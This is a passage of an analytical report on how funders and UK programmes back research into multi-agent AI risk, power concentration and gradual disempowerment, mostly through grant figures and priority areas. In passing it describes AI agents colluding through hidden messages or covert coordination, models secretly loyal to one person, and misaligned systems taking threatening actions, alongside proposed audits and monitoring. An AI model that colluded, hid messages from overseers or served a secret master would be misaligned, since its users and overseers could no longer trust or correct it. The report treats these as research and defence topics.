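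The Cooperative AI Foundation reports that its *Concordia Contest* drew 197 participants and 878 submission attempts, with 25 teams in the final evaluation. Taehun Cha, a PhD candidate at Korea University, won first place, and an independent entrant came second. The foundation said 15 final entries did better than its best baseline agent. But in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) report a statistical analysis in which only five agents were clearly better than the baseline.

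The average score was 0.426 on a scale from the worst possible result in each scenario to the best. Agents did particularly badly when they had to persuade others or discourage antisocial behaviour. Several participants told the organisers that their agents had scored much higher in the practice scenarios, which suggests that they had overfitted their code to those scenarios. All the results come from one small model, so they are poor evidence of how well current agents can cooperate.

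The contest's main goal was to recruit researchers, and the results were mixed. Tewolde and Akash Kundu, who co-led his first studies of cooperation mechanisms, are both among its notable contributors. But Concordia had about a third as many participants as Melting Pot, which had more than 600. Although the drop may reflect the difficulty of writing code for new and changing software, the two contests are not evidence of growing interest.

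Ranking agents in a cooperation contest also gives them an incentive to make their rivals do worse. In 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* examined how to reward entrants.

### Fellows and trainees

The Cooperative AI Foundation received 240 applications for its 2026 PhD fellowship and chose 14 fellows. *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* describes this as a 35% increase in applications over the first cohort and as evidence of rapidly growing interest. A 35% increase implies about 178 applications the year before. But in March 2025, Tilli (2025) wrote in *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* that the first cohort had 150 applications and 16 fellows, which would make the increase 60%. Applications clearly rose on either count, but the foundation does not explain the difference.

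But the number of fellows fell slightly, so the programme itself did not put more people to work on the subject. Many applicants were presumably already PhD students who would continue their research without a fellowship. The benefits include money for computing and conferences, and the highest-ranked applicants can receive up to $40,000 a year for living expenses, which would attract students with little interest in multi-agent risk. A second year of publicity would also bring in more applications even if no more researchers were interested in the subject.

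Without matching figures for programmes on misalignment, the increase also cannot show that multi-agent risk gained a larger share of AI safety research. The fellows' interests are also broader than the threat model. One plans to look inside models for the circuits that let agents coordinate covertly, and another wants to test for collusion by planting decoy agents. Others study how AI can help human groups deliberate, or how to make decision-support systems statistically reliable.

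The list of fellows suggests that early grants helped build a research community. Foerster supervises two of the 14 fellows, and two other grant recipients jointly advise a third fellow. The list also suggests that the community is small. Conitzer and Foerster are both advisers to the foundation, whose rules allow advisers to receive grants but require outside reviewers to play an important role in assessing those grants.

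The Cooperative AI Foundation also pays for places in other organisations' training programmes. Its *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers* describes a cooperative AI track at PIBBSS, a fellowship that draws on the study of natural and social systems. One fellow studied how norms of cooperation evolve among groups of language-model agents. At MATS, the foundation spent $34,147 on two scholars. One developed a way to measure how much power a language-model agent has in its environment, and the other studied how well models can judge their own and other models' knowledge.

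Tilli says it is too early to measure the foundation's long-term effects because many funded projects are unfinished. Its impact report therefore relies mostly on counts of activities and surveys of participants. In one survey, 74% of those at its 2024 summer school said the event made them more motivated to pursue careers in cooperative AI. People who attend such a school are already interested in the field, and they may overstate the school's effect when their host asks about it. A better measure would be how many of them work in the field several years later, compared with similar applicants the foundation rejected.

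### From a list of risks to a $10 million call

In February 2025 the foundation published Hammond and colleagues' report, which describes three types of failure: miscoordination, conflict and collusion. The report came out after that year's grant deadline, so its clearest influence is on the joint call of June 2026, which lists it as one of three sources. Most of the report's seven risk factors have a close match in the research agenda in Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*.

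| Risk factor | How harm can arise | Closest topics in the joint call |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents with private information deceive each other or fail to agree | Proving facts about an agent without exposing its secrets |
| Network effects | An error or attack spreads from one agent to others | Tests for spreading attacks and chains of failures |
| Selection pressures | Competition or training favours agents with undesirable traits | How training data and objectives affect cooperation |
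| Destabilising dynamics | Agents react to one another in a feedback loop | Circuit breakers and limits on how fast agents act |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make believable promises, or use commitments as threats | Conditional commitments, reputation and dispute resolution |
| Emergent agency | A group has goals or abilities that none of its members has | Defining collective agency and testing groups for dangerous abilities |
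| Multi-agent security | Attackers exploit the connections between agents | Agent identity, access control and defences against fake identities |

The joint call matches the report least closely on selection pressures. The report also discusses military conflict and coercion, which two of the foundation's 2025 grants addressed, but the call has no topic devoted to either. The call focuses on technical problems in networks of agents with different owners.

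Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation launched the call with support from Google.org, Google's charitable arm. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* announced up to $10 million. That is nearly three times the total of the foundation's 17 published grants, but about 6% of Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety spending in 2025. Grants of up to $300,000 are for pilot studies and other focused projects, and grants of $300,000 to $1 million are for more ambitious work. At the maximum grant size, the full $10 million would fund ten projects.

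The agenda has four sections. In the first, the funders ask for realistic simulations in which many advanced agents use tools and trade with one another over long periods. They stress this section because researchers need the simulations to compare methods in the other three. The second section covers how the properties of individual agents and of their networks produce group behaviour. The third is about the technical systems that agents use to identify themselves and make agreements, and the fourth is about monitoring and controlling groups of agents after companies deploy them.

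Companies' incentives explain the gaps that the funders expect the market to leave. Each company has a reason to make its own agents reliable, but less reason to pay for protection against failures that arise between its agents and those of other companies, especially when much of the harm falls on outsiders. Common rules for communication between agents can also become hard to replace once many companies use them, even if their designers paid too little attention to security.

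The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, which gives the rules of the call, makes this argument a selection criterion called "philanthropic fit". Applicants must show why commercial interests are unlikely to solve the problem they want to study. For-profit companies may join a project but cannot lead one. The criterion is probably easiest to meet for work on group behaviour and hardest for work on identity and payment systems, because companies need those systems in order to sell agents.

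### ARIA's Scaling Trust

The other two sources of the call are Google DeepMind's paper *Distributional AGI Safety* and the thesis of Scaling Trust, an ARIA programme. *Distributional AGI Safety* considers the possibility that highly capable AI will emerge from a network of less capable, specialised systems.

Scaling Trust is about how agents that act online and in the physical world can make binding agreements without an intermediary. Suppose one company's delivery agent wants to hire another company's warehouse robot. Today the deal would usually go through a platform, a bank or a contract lawyer. ARIA imagines software that would let these two agents, and very large numbers of others, make secure contracts directly.

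ARIA argues that this could preserve pluralism and make new kinds of coordination possible. Presumably, the concern is that if every transaction had to pass through a few large platforms, their owners would gain influence over everyone who used agents. The programme is therefore also relevant to power concentration. Contracts produced the most cooperation in CoopEval, which gives some support to ARIA's interest in them, but the contracts in that experiment were guaranteed to work. Scaling Trust has to make them secure against agents that cheat.

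The programme's aims are partly economic, so counting all of it as AI safety research would exaggerate the attention paid to multi-agent risk. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports research on emerging technologies, runs a grant programme that is similarly hard to classify. Its multi-agent area invites prototypes that prevent collusion and deception, as well as AI that helps people negotiate. Past projects include tests of whether agents can collude through hidden messages, but also an online tool for workshops about AI's future and a study of how a single agent might come to understand its place in its environment. The Cooperative AI Foundation is a past recipient, so adding the two funders' spending could count some money twice.

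Applications to the joint call closed on August 8, 2026, and the funders expected to announce awards that autumn. As of November 24, the Cooperative AI Foundation's website listed no awards, so the call cannot yet account for any change in published research.

### The effect of agents in use

Interest in multi-agent risk may have grown mainly because companies began to deploy agents. Hammond and colleagues attribute the earlier neglect partly to the rarity of advanced multi-agent systems. If they are right, the spread of these systems should attract researchers even without special funding. In a job advertisement, *Chief Executive Officer* (2026), the Cooperative AI Foundation said that advanced agents were entering society much sooner than it had expected when it was founded. It added that its research priorities, and even its understanding of cooperative AI, might need to change.

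The timing partly supports this explanation. In 2024 the foundation had money to spend but could not find enough suitable proposals. Two years later, several larger organisations joined it in a much bigger call. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) justified the call by the prospect of millions of agents from different organisations interacting online. Governments also had practical reasons to take an interest. In August 2026 the Australian government published a framework for deploying agents across organisational boundaries, set out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026). The framework was commissioned for a government department and did not come from any of these research calls.

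Deployment is only part of the explanation, because the foundation was supporting labs in 2021 and more than 100 teams entered Melting Pot in 2023, before agents based on language models were in wide use. When larger funders became interested, they could draw on an existing list of risks and on researchers who had worked on the subject for years. They already had close ties to the foundation. Two of its five trustees, Allan Dafoe and Thore Graepel, work at Google DeepMind.

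Deployment probably created much of the new demand, while the earlier grants probably influenced which questions the new funders asked and who was ready to answer them. The foundation expects to do more itself. Fernández Ashman (2026), in *CAIF Appoints First CEO*, announced that Brigit Goebelbecker would become CEO in October 2026 after helping the UK AI Security Institute grow from dozens of staff to hundreds. The chair of the trustees said it was time for the foundation to "accelerate and scale its efforts".

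## Calls on power concentration and gradual disempowerment

At least two funders have issued calls specifically on power concentration. The Future of Life Institute opened *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration* in 2024, offering up to $4 million, and Longview Philanthropy followed with its own call in 2026. Funding for gradual disempowerment has mostly come through programmes that also cover other subjects.

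### A call that doubled as a survey

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that tries to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks. It wanted to use the call to find out who was working on power concentration and how, as well as to fund promising projects. It defined the danger broadly, to include governments using AI to watch and control their citizens, AI companies becoming more powerful than elected governments, and uncontrolled superintelligence leaving no human in charge. Most people in the field would class the last of these as misalignment.

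The suggested topics included AI under public control, assistants loyal to their individual users, and ways to share income once human labour has little value. FLI discouraged projects that ignored AI's rapid progress or the need for safety, that merely strengthened existing checks on power, or that equated wide access to AI with democracy. It also discouraged decentralised schemes that would hand power to AI systems instead of people. This last concern is close to gradual disempowerment, the subject of a paper that Kulveit and colleagues published months later.

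FLI funded 13 projects after outside experts had reviewed the applications. Nine of them show the range.

| Kind of work | Projects |
|---|---|
| Journalism | Articles in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on how AI developers gain influence; an investigation by CalMatters and The Markup into who controls AI development |
| Law | Guidance on national security in antitrust cases about AI; a review of laws and programmes on AI-enabled mass surveillance |
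| Forecasting and measurement | An index of how AI enables power concentration under different types of government; forecasts of "lock-in", in which power structures become permanent |
| Technical work | Simulations for testing defences against AI manipulation; safeguards that are hard to remove from open-weight models, which anyone can download; a system that pays data owners each time someone queries their data |

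The last of these projects received by far the most money. The Future of Life Institute's *OpenMined Foundation* (2025) lists the award as $1,661,750, more than three times the $500,000 top of FLI's expected range. The Future of Life Institute's *Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative* (2025) lists $157,565 for the index of power concentration. Secondary listings put the total for the 13 awards at about $5.6 million. If that is right, FLI spent about 40% more than its advertised maximum total, and OpenMined received about 30% of the money.

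OpenMined's system would let publishers and research institutions keep their data on their own machines, decide who may use it and charge for each query. AI companies would have less control over a resource they need. That fits FLI's broad definition, but it has little to do with a small group replacing soldiers and officials with AI. The index, the lock-in forecasts and the review of surveillance laws are closer to that danger. Counting the whole $5.6 million as research on lasting control by a few people would therefore overstate the amount.

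Some of the money extended existing work. CalMatters and The Markup planned to expand a set of tools to track AI companies' campaign contributions and lobbying. The Center for AI Safety's proposed safeguards project built on its earlier work and included a further call to other researchers. The Collective Intelligence Project, which develops ways for large groups to make decisions about AI, won $400,000. The Future of Life Institute's *Collective Intelligence Project* (2023) records an earlier FLI grant to the group of $150,000. Larger grants to known groups can still produce research that would not otherwise exist, but funders learn less from them about who else is working on the problem.

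### Longview Philanthropy's twelve areas

Longview Philanthropy defined the danger more narrowly than FLI did and accepted a wider range of remedies. It thinks that within five years a small group could take steps towards lasting control that others would struggle to reverse. Autocracies can end when leaders die, foreign powers intervene or citizens rebel. A regime with advanced AI might survive all three, because its AI could carry on the founders' goals and give it overwhelming military and economic strength.

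Longview admits that it has no detailed forecast of how this would happen. Manifund's *Detailed threat models for AI enabled extreme power concentration*, a fundraising page, similarly argues that existing accounts rarely trace a concrete path from today's systems to entrenched control, or explain how different paths affect one another. Its writer was asking for money to fill that gap, but Longview also included basic research in its list of twelve priority areas.

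| Priority area | Example of work that Longview wanted |
|---|---|
| Foundational research | Ways to regulate AI without concentrating power |
| Situation monitoring | Detecting secret agreements between governments and AI companies |
| AI integrity and secret loyalties | Methods for finding models that secretly serve one person |
| Company policies | Limits on what AI companies supply to governments |
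| Law-following AI | Systems through which government AI can report illegal requests |
| Oversight of AI in government | Rules that require agencies to keep records of what AI agents do |
| Autonomous weapons | Chains of command that avoid overly central control |
| Mass surveillance | Model laws on domestic surveillance |
| Political economy | New systems of taxation and redistribution |
| AI tools for citizens | Platforms on which large groups can deliberate |
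| Computing power in democracies | Analysis of where computing power is located and who benefits |
| Field-building | Training, conferences and books |

Law-following AI, government oversight and autonomous weapons all concern the loss of people who could refuse an order. Company policies and the location of computing power have more to do with who has access to the best systems. The list is broad enough that a good applicant from almost any relevant discipline could find a suitable topic on it.

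Longview expected to pay between $100,000 and $2 million a year for most projects, whereas FLI offered $100,000 to $500,000 for a whole project. Longview asked for useful results within months and for plans that accounted for continued AI progress. The written proposal was only 300 words, so newcomers could apply easily, but assessors had little to judge apart from the applicant's record.

Career funding typically covers about three months, though strong candidates can get six to 12. Longview hoped to attract former intelligence officers, legislative staff, economists and investigative journalists, as well as AI researchers. Three months is long enough to read the literature and write a plan. Most people would need a job or a second grant to stay in the field afterwards, so the funding's effect depends on whether Longview or someone else also funds organisations that can hire them.

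As of November 26, 2026, Longview's page for the call listed no awards. Longview had planned to evaluate proposals as they came in, so it may have made grants without announcing them.

### Secret loyalties

A model with a secret loyalty puts the interests of one person or small group ahead of its users, its other instructions and the law. Longview worries that such a model could spread through governments and markets and then make millions of small choices that strengthen that person or group and weaken their opponents.

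Bias in small choices is hard to detect one choice at a time. In an invented example, a model chooses between pairs of equally qualified job candidates. In each pair, one candidate is an ally of the model's master. The model picks the ally 51% of the time, instead of the 50% expected from a fair model. An auditor who checks 100 choices would expect to find only one extra ally, but chance alone typically moves the count by about five. Over a million choices, the model would pick about 10,000 extra allies, while chance would typically move the count by only about 500. The auditor could then be confident of the bias, but would need records of a huge number of decisions and some idea of whose allies to look for.

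Longview suggests logging what a model does, which would supply such records. It also suggests hashing a model's weights, which means computing a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters them. An independent registry could hold the fingerprint so that customers could check their copy of the model against it. This would expose tampering after registration, but not a loyalty that the company's own staff had built in earlier, because the registry would then hold the fingerprint of the compromised model. To find such a loyalty, auditors would need reliable records of the training data and how developers used it, which Longview also proposes.

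Ordinary security measures protect a company from outsiders and disloyal employees. Researchers studying secret loyalties must also consider that the company's leaders might be the attackers, so somebody outside the company has to hold part of the evidence. But Longview warns that a government could use the same checks to control how companies train their models. For example, a state inspector with the power to block secretly loyal models might also be able to make a company train one.

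### Law-following AI

Longview regards AI that follows the law as a minimum defence against abuse in government and the economy, because an AI that obeys every instruction would carry out illegal orders that a human official might refuse.

Building such a system requires answers to legal questions as well as technical ones. Suppose an official gives an AI agent an order that looks valid but that the agent predicts a court would strike down. If the agent refuses, it acts on a ruling that no court has made. If it obeys, the harm may be complete before a judge hears the case. Giving the AI a broad right to refuse would also transfer some power from elected officials to the system, or to whoever trained it to interpret the law.

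Some dangerous orders may be lawful. Longview asks what an AI should do if an order breaks no domestic law but would cause mass harm, violate international law or make later abuses easier. A leader who controls the legislature can also change the law before giving the order. Law-following AI would therefore be most useful early in a seizure of power, while courts are still independent and the leader still has to break the law to gain power.

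Longview invited both guidance on hard cases and technical methods for making models follow the law reliably. Few people have training in both constitutional law and machine learning, which is a good reason to combine project grants with career funding. This topic is also more clearly distinct from alignment with a user's wishes than secret loyalties are, because the user may be the danger.

### Work outside the count of safety research

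If Longview's call succeeds, counts of AI safety research may miss much of the result. The funder asked applicants to focus on power concentration "rather than adjacent issues like AI safety" and did not want projects that would only "marginally advance the literature". A model law, a newspaper investigation or a new rule on government records could be what it hoped for without appearing in a database of safety papers.

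Papers on secret loyalties would be easier to find, but many could end up in the count for misalignment. A better measure of the call's effect would track what each grant recipient produced, including work outside academic journals.

Funders outside AI safety also pay for research on concentrated power. The European AI & Society Fund's *AI & Market Power* reports on eight fellowship teams, 14 people in all, that the fund backed in November 2024. The teams studied how Microsoft, Amazon and Google control cloud computing and influence start-ups through investment. In November 2025, the Ford Foundation approved $367,500 for a year of research by the AI Now Institute on the harm done by concentrated power in the technology industry.

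These projects mostly concern power that companies already have. The European fellows concluded that concentration in AI markets is a present problem, whereas Longview is concerned with more extreme concentration in the future. The first may lead to the second, because a company that dominates cloud computing is well placed to keep the best AI for itself. But Longview told applicants to avoid technology policy in general, so many studies of market power would not meet its criteria.

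The choice can change the share a lot. In another invented example, safety funders spend $500 million in total, 2% of it ($10 million) on power concentration. Counting $10 million of outside research on market power as well raises the share to almost 4%, although no safety funder has changed its behaviour. A fair comparison would also have to count outside work related to the other threat models, such as academic research on the reliability of software agents.

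### Gradual disempowerment inside other programmes

The clearest support for research on gradual disempowerment comes from programmes with other names. None of the calls from Open Philanthropy, FLI, Longview or the Foresight Institute is devoted to the subject, though a smaller funder may have issued one that is.

The closest match to this topic is the Foresight Institute's call on coordination and accountability, a section of its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP* that closed on October 31, 2026. One of the section's three areas is "human empowerment". Foresight proposes that people should keep control over a decision when their control improves the result, when it is right in itself even if performance suffers, or when they could not regain it after giving it up. Otherwise, it thinks insisting on human control may waste the benefits of AI.

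Foresight wants evidence and working tools that help people tell these cases apart. It is also interested in ways to detect hollow oversight, where a human officially approves an AI's decisions but has no real influence over them. Researchers could, for example, insert errors into an AI's recommendations and measure how often the human in charge notices.

However, Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss that can come from many individually reasonable choices. A ministry might hand tasks to AI one at a time, where AI does each task better and officials could take any one of them back. After a hundred such decisions, there may be nobody left who knows how to run the ministry without AI. Foresight's rule about irreversible choices would help only if someone applied it to the whole series as well as to each task. A project on that problem would fit the call well, but none of the call's example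 projects mentions it.

The sums are also small. Foresight normally gives $30,000 to $100,000, with the smaller amounts going to human empowerment and AI insurance. The insurance area covers how insurers could assess AI companies independently of governments and the companies themselves, and what to do when the possible damage exceeds what an insurer could pay. Foresight strongly prefers applicants who will work in person at one of its centres, which further narrows the pool of applicants. It expected to take about three months to review applications, so decisions should come early in 2027.

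Longview's political economy area covers the risk of an AI version of the "resource curse", the economists' term for the troubles of countries that depend on exports such as oil. Governments would depend on income from AI instead, which is almost the same mechanism that Kulveit and colleagues describe. But Longview worries mainly that economic upheaval will make despotism more likely or lead a government to nationalise AI development. A study of a future in which no human group ends up in charge would be harder to fit under Longview's definition of the area.

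The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organises grants mainly for the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, created separate tracks for freedom and fairness in 2024, according to its *S-Process Tracks* (2026). The freedom track concerns how to avoid concentrations of authority in governments, companies or elsewhere. The fairness track concerns how AI can empower people who have little power now. For 2026, SFF gave each track an estimated budget of $2 million to $4 million and three evaluators, called recommenders.

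Recommenders estimate how much good each extra dollar would do for an applicant, and the donor decides how much weight to give each recommender's judgment. Every recommender can support any eligible applicant, so a track's spending may have little to do with its theme. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* shows how large the difference can be:

| Part of the 2025 round | Sorted by recommenders' track | Sorted by applicants' stated aims |
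|---|---|---|
| Freedom | $13.99 million | $1.11 million |
| Fairness | $1.8 million | $3.6 million |
| Both freedom and fairness | n/a | $10.71 million |
| Main track, or neither aim | $14.97 million | $18.91 million |
| Average of all recommenders | $3.58 million | n/a |

The $13.99 million does not measure spending on power concentration. The freedom recommenders' largest listed award, $1.56 million, went to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is best known for warning about misaligned superintelligence. SFF also says that crossing between tracks made the labels less meaningful.

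One recipient, the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, has a closer link to gradual disempowerment because its leader, Jan Kulveit, is the first author of the paper that set out the threat model. SFF recommended $706,000 for the group in 2025, including $689,000 through the freedom recommenders. For 2026, SFF lists $1.58 million for it from Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, including $228,000 that depends on matching donations from others. This is general support, which the group can spend on any of its research, so the grants show growing confidence in the group but not how much work on gradual disempowerment they funded.

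For 2026, SFF also set aside an estimated $2 million to $4 million for "human self-enhancement and empowerment". It argues that people who become more capable, especially more intelligent, could keep pace with AI in the economy. This would address the cause that Kulveit and colleagues identify, since organisations would have less reason to replace people. But AI may improve much faster than any safe method of enhancing human intelligence, in which case the research would come too late to prevent people from losing influence.

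Outside AI safety, the philanthropic initiative Humanity AI (2026) announced a $10 million open call in September for American nonprofits. It wants communities to have more collective power over AI in education, work and culture, and it favours AI that improves people's work over AI that replaces them. Economy and culture are two of the three areas in which Kulveit and colleagues expect humans to lose influence. A project that gave a union or an arts organisation lasting control over how its members use AI could be useful evidence about how to resist that loss, even if its organisers did not know the concept of gradual disempowerment.

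### Political work and its risks

Some people object that research on these dangers is political. Its subjects include named companies, sitting governments and the distribution of income, so opponents can easily present it as an attack on one party. This could discourage officials from using the research and make AI safety as a whole look partisan.

Longview refuses proposals that are partisan or aim to influence elections, but it still makes many political judgments. For instance, it wants democracies to build computing power faster than authoritarian states do, and it concentrates on oversight of democratic governments because it thinks authoritarian ones are harder to influence. Neither position is neutral, though people of different parties may agree with both.

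SFF instead runs separate tracks for freedom and fairness, each with reviewers who believe in that value. It argues that both values benefit everyone, but that each is often championed by one side of politics, so a committee looking for consensus may undervalue them. Separate tracks protect unpopular ideas better than a ban on partisanship does, but reviewers chosen for their strong support of a value may be slower to notice when a project serves a political cause rather than that value.

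A second objection is that the work could backfire. A detailed account of how to seize power with AI could help someone do it, and a system for inspecting AI models could give the state more control over them. Longview asks applicants to identify the main ways their projects could fail or do harm, including misuse of the results. It gives credit for understanding these risks and does not require projects to be free of them. But applicants have a reason to play down dangers, and may not see them. This safeguard works best if assessors also ask someone with opposing views to look for harms the applicant missed.

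Publication rules make the problem harder. Foresight requires recipients to release their code, data and results openly. Longview requires the same of companies it funds, but allows them to withhold results for legitimate security reasons. Open publication lets the public check the work and stops one company from keeping a useful defence to itself. But Longview's exception is safer for a catalogue of weaknesses in a country's military chain of command.

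## Government grant programmes

ARIA already spends public money on multi-agent risk through Scaling Trust, which it runs, and the 2026 joint call, which it helped fund. Other government programmes have a broader scope. Governments answer to everyone AI might harm, so they have a reason to fund research that no company can sell. In June 2026 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and the defence research agency DARPA announced a joint programme called AI Forge. NSF said that many problems important to national security remained underexplored because solving them had no immediate commercial use. Catherine Régis, who co-directs a Canadian research programme on AI safety, warned that without independent public research, the gap between private spending on AI development and public spending on safety would keep growing (Lowey, 2025, *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*).

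Governments are also well placed to use the results. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the British science ministry, tells applicants that their work could inform its tests of AI models and its policy advice. One of its grants went to the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, for a project on AI in high-hazard industries. Public research funders also know the universities well and have established ways of finding expert reviewers.

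The purposes and rules of government programmes limit what they can fund. Many have to serve national security or economic growth as well as safety. AISI normally pays for Challenge Fund projects only after it has approved a final evaluation report, though it may agree to some earlier payments. A large university can cover a researcher's salary in the meantime, but a new nonprofit may be unable to. Such payment rules probably make it harder to fund work on threat models that few established institutions study.

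Power concentration is an especially awkward subject for a government to fund because the government itself may be the group that seizes power. A state can fund research on limits to its own power, just as it funds courts and auditors, but a programme meant to strengthen national security is unlikely to do so.

### Three British programmes

AISI opened three grant programmes in less than a year. The first was a partnership with two public research funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK.

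| | Systemic AI Safety Grants | Challenge Fund | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | October 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
| Budget | £4 million for the first phase | £5 million | Over £15 million, later £27 million |
| Size of grants | Up to £200,000 | £50,000 to £200,000 | £50,000 to £1 million |
| Partners | Two public research funders | None named at launch | Governments, AI companies and philanthropic funders |
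| Applications | Over 300 | No published figure | Over 800 |
| Awards | 20 | No published list | 60 in the first round |

The Systemic AI Safety Grants came closest to deliberately moving research towards neglected dangers. The UK government's *Systemic AI safety fast grants*, a notice from May 2024, explained that AISI had so far concentrated on misuse of AI models and accidental harm from them, and argued that the risks also depend on the systems and infrastructure around a model. AISI's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* invited research on misinformation, critical infrastructure, changes in the labour market and how different AI agents might interact outside the laboratory. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* reported that the government had earmarked £8.5 million for the programme, including £4 million for the first phase.

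Outside reviewers cut the applications to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and AISI made the final choice. AISI's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced* lists the title of each project, which is enough to classify the projects roughly.

| Main subject | Awards | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| AI in workplaces, industries and public services | 10 | Language models in clinics; AI agents in judicial decisions |
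| Misinformation and privacy | 4 | Disinformation during security incidents; smart wearables |
| Interaction between AI agents | 3 | Agents in competitive and cooperative games; agents in telecoms |
| Behaviour or security of a single system | 3 | Agents that operate a computer; how an AI should make hard choices |

By this count, 14 awards concern failures across society or within one sector, three concern groups of agents, and three concern single systems. Some titles are hard to classify. For example, a project on models that can work out where someone took a photograph is about privacy, but it could also count as a study of how single models behave. Many of the 14 cover only one sector, such as clinics or self-driving cars, rather than society as a whole. A University of Nottingham project with a wider scope is developing ways to investigate AI incidents and learn from them, much as other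 industries do after accidents.

Only a few of the awards address the threat models this report has followed so far. The three projects on interacting agents address multi-agent risk. In one, researchers at the University of Edinburgh are studying agents in games, where AISI wants to know how competition or collusion could emerge without anyone designing it. The project on hard choices is the closest to misalignment, because AISI hopes better decision theory will lead AI systems to make choices more in line with what people want. Power concentration and gradual disempowerment do not appear in any of the titles. Most of the other projects deal with misuse, accidents or loss of privacy.

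Some of the work is still relevant to gradual disempowerment. AISI says the projects include research on how automation affects operators' skills and on the risks of using AI in local government decisions. But a study of one kind of workplace cannot show what happens when people lose such skills across the economy and government at once.

The three multi-agent projects could have received at most £600,000 between them, close to the roughly £660,000 that the Cooperative AI Foundation awarded in 2024. A broad government programme could therefore give almost as much to multi-agent research as the field's specialist funder did, without making it the main theme.

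The Challenge Fund is harder to assess because its stated research areas are the only available evidence of which threat models it favoured. It was open to universities and nonprofits worldwide, and Business Wales' *Challenge Fund* lists its four areas as safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience. The first three mostly concern the behaviour of AI models and how people can restrain them. AISI promised to announce successful projects within 12 weeks of the launch, but its grants page lists none. The fund's notice on Contracts Finder (2025), the government's register of contracts and tenders, gives a deadline of August 1, 2025, and also lists no awards.

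### The Alignment Project

AISI's *Our priority research areas* limits the Alignment Project to risks from misaligned AI systems. Applicants had to address either how to stop AI systems from taking actions that threaten collective security, even if they try to, or how to design systems that do not try. All 60 awards therefore address misalignment, at least in their stated purpose.

The programme attracted a much wider range of disciplines than threat models. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* says the applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and that the winners work in fields including mathematics, economics and cognitive science. AISI organised its research agenda as questions for particular disciplines, so that specialists could start work without first learning the whole field. In interpretability, Open Philanthropy similarly sought new methods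 for an old threat model.

One award went to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for a system called Scientist AI. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. They communicate in ordinary language so people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, which should make it less likely to deceive anyone. The system also records the source of its information and how trustworthy that source is, to help it separate fact from opinion.

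Another award went to the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues. They use mechanism design, the study of rules that give people or organisations a reason to behave as the designer wants. They are studying the rules around AI systems in use and how a system's behaviour adapts to its users over time. They are also studying "memory design", in which developers influence an AI system's behaviour by making it forget something, an option employers do not have with human employees.

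A third project, at Stanford, concerns the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model during training. Current optimisers make it hard to predict which of many possible solutions training will produce. The researchers' alternative follows a known probability distribution, and they want to find out whether this would let developers steer training away from misaligned solutions.

The three projects use very different methods, but two of them are about how to build a single system. The economists' project is closer to a social problem and its results might help with multi-agent risk, though it does not cover who controls the institutions that write the rules.

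The Alignment Project was large for its field. Its initial budget was £15 million, or roughly $20 million, while Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy had funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight work in the previous year. That estimate covers a narrower category than the $46 million that Coefficient Giving reports for all technical AI safety. As new partners joined, the project's budget rose to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. An equal split of the full amount would give each of the 60 projects £450,000.

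Not all of this money comes from government, because Schmidt Sciences and Anthropic also support the programme. Both already fund AI safety work, so some of the money may have gone to similar research anyway.

AISI first said it would open another round in summer 2026. AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely that year, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants. Researchers who came from other disciplines for the first round may therefore have to find money elsewhere to continue.

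### From "Safety" to "Security"

The AI Safety Institute (AISI) became the AI Security Institute on February 14, 2025. Less than three weeks later, the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* described the new programme as part of the institute's "renewed security focus" and emphasised national security and AI misuse.

The topics of AISI's grants changed after it was renamed. Its only open grant programme before then, the Systemic AI Safety Grants, spent up to £4 million on risks to society beyond the capabilities of individual models, and mentioned labour markets and misinformation. Afterwards, societal resilience was one of four areas in the Challenge Fund, and the Alignment Project did not cover it. If societal resilience received a quarter of the Challenge Fund, it would get £1.25 million, or about 4% of the two later programmes' combined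 budget of £32 million. Both the amount and the share would then have fallen, but AISI has not published the awards needed to check this.

AISI's new name may not mark a change of direction. AISI had concentrated on models before the Systemic AI Safety Grants, so those grants were the exception, and the later programmes returned to its usual subject. The Challenge Fund opened so soon after the renaming that staff had probably planned much of it beforehand. Both before and after the renaming, the government justified the grants partly by saying that public trust would increase AI adoption and economic growth.

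The Alignment Project grew because companies, foundations and other governments were willing to join it, and misalignment already had an established research agenda. An emphasis on national security does not explain why most of the new money went to alignment, since a security agency might be expected to put cyberattacks and bioweapons first. The government had earmarked another £4.5 million for systemic safety, but AISI's grants page describes no second phase.

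### Canada

The Canadian AI Safety Institute began in November 2024. CIFAR, a research organisation that also manages Canada's national AI strategy, runs the institute's main research programme. The Government of Canada records a contribution of C$27 million to CIFAR for the period up to March 2029.

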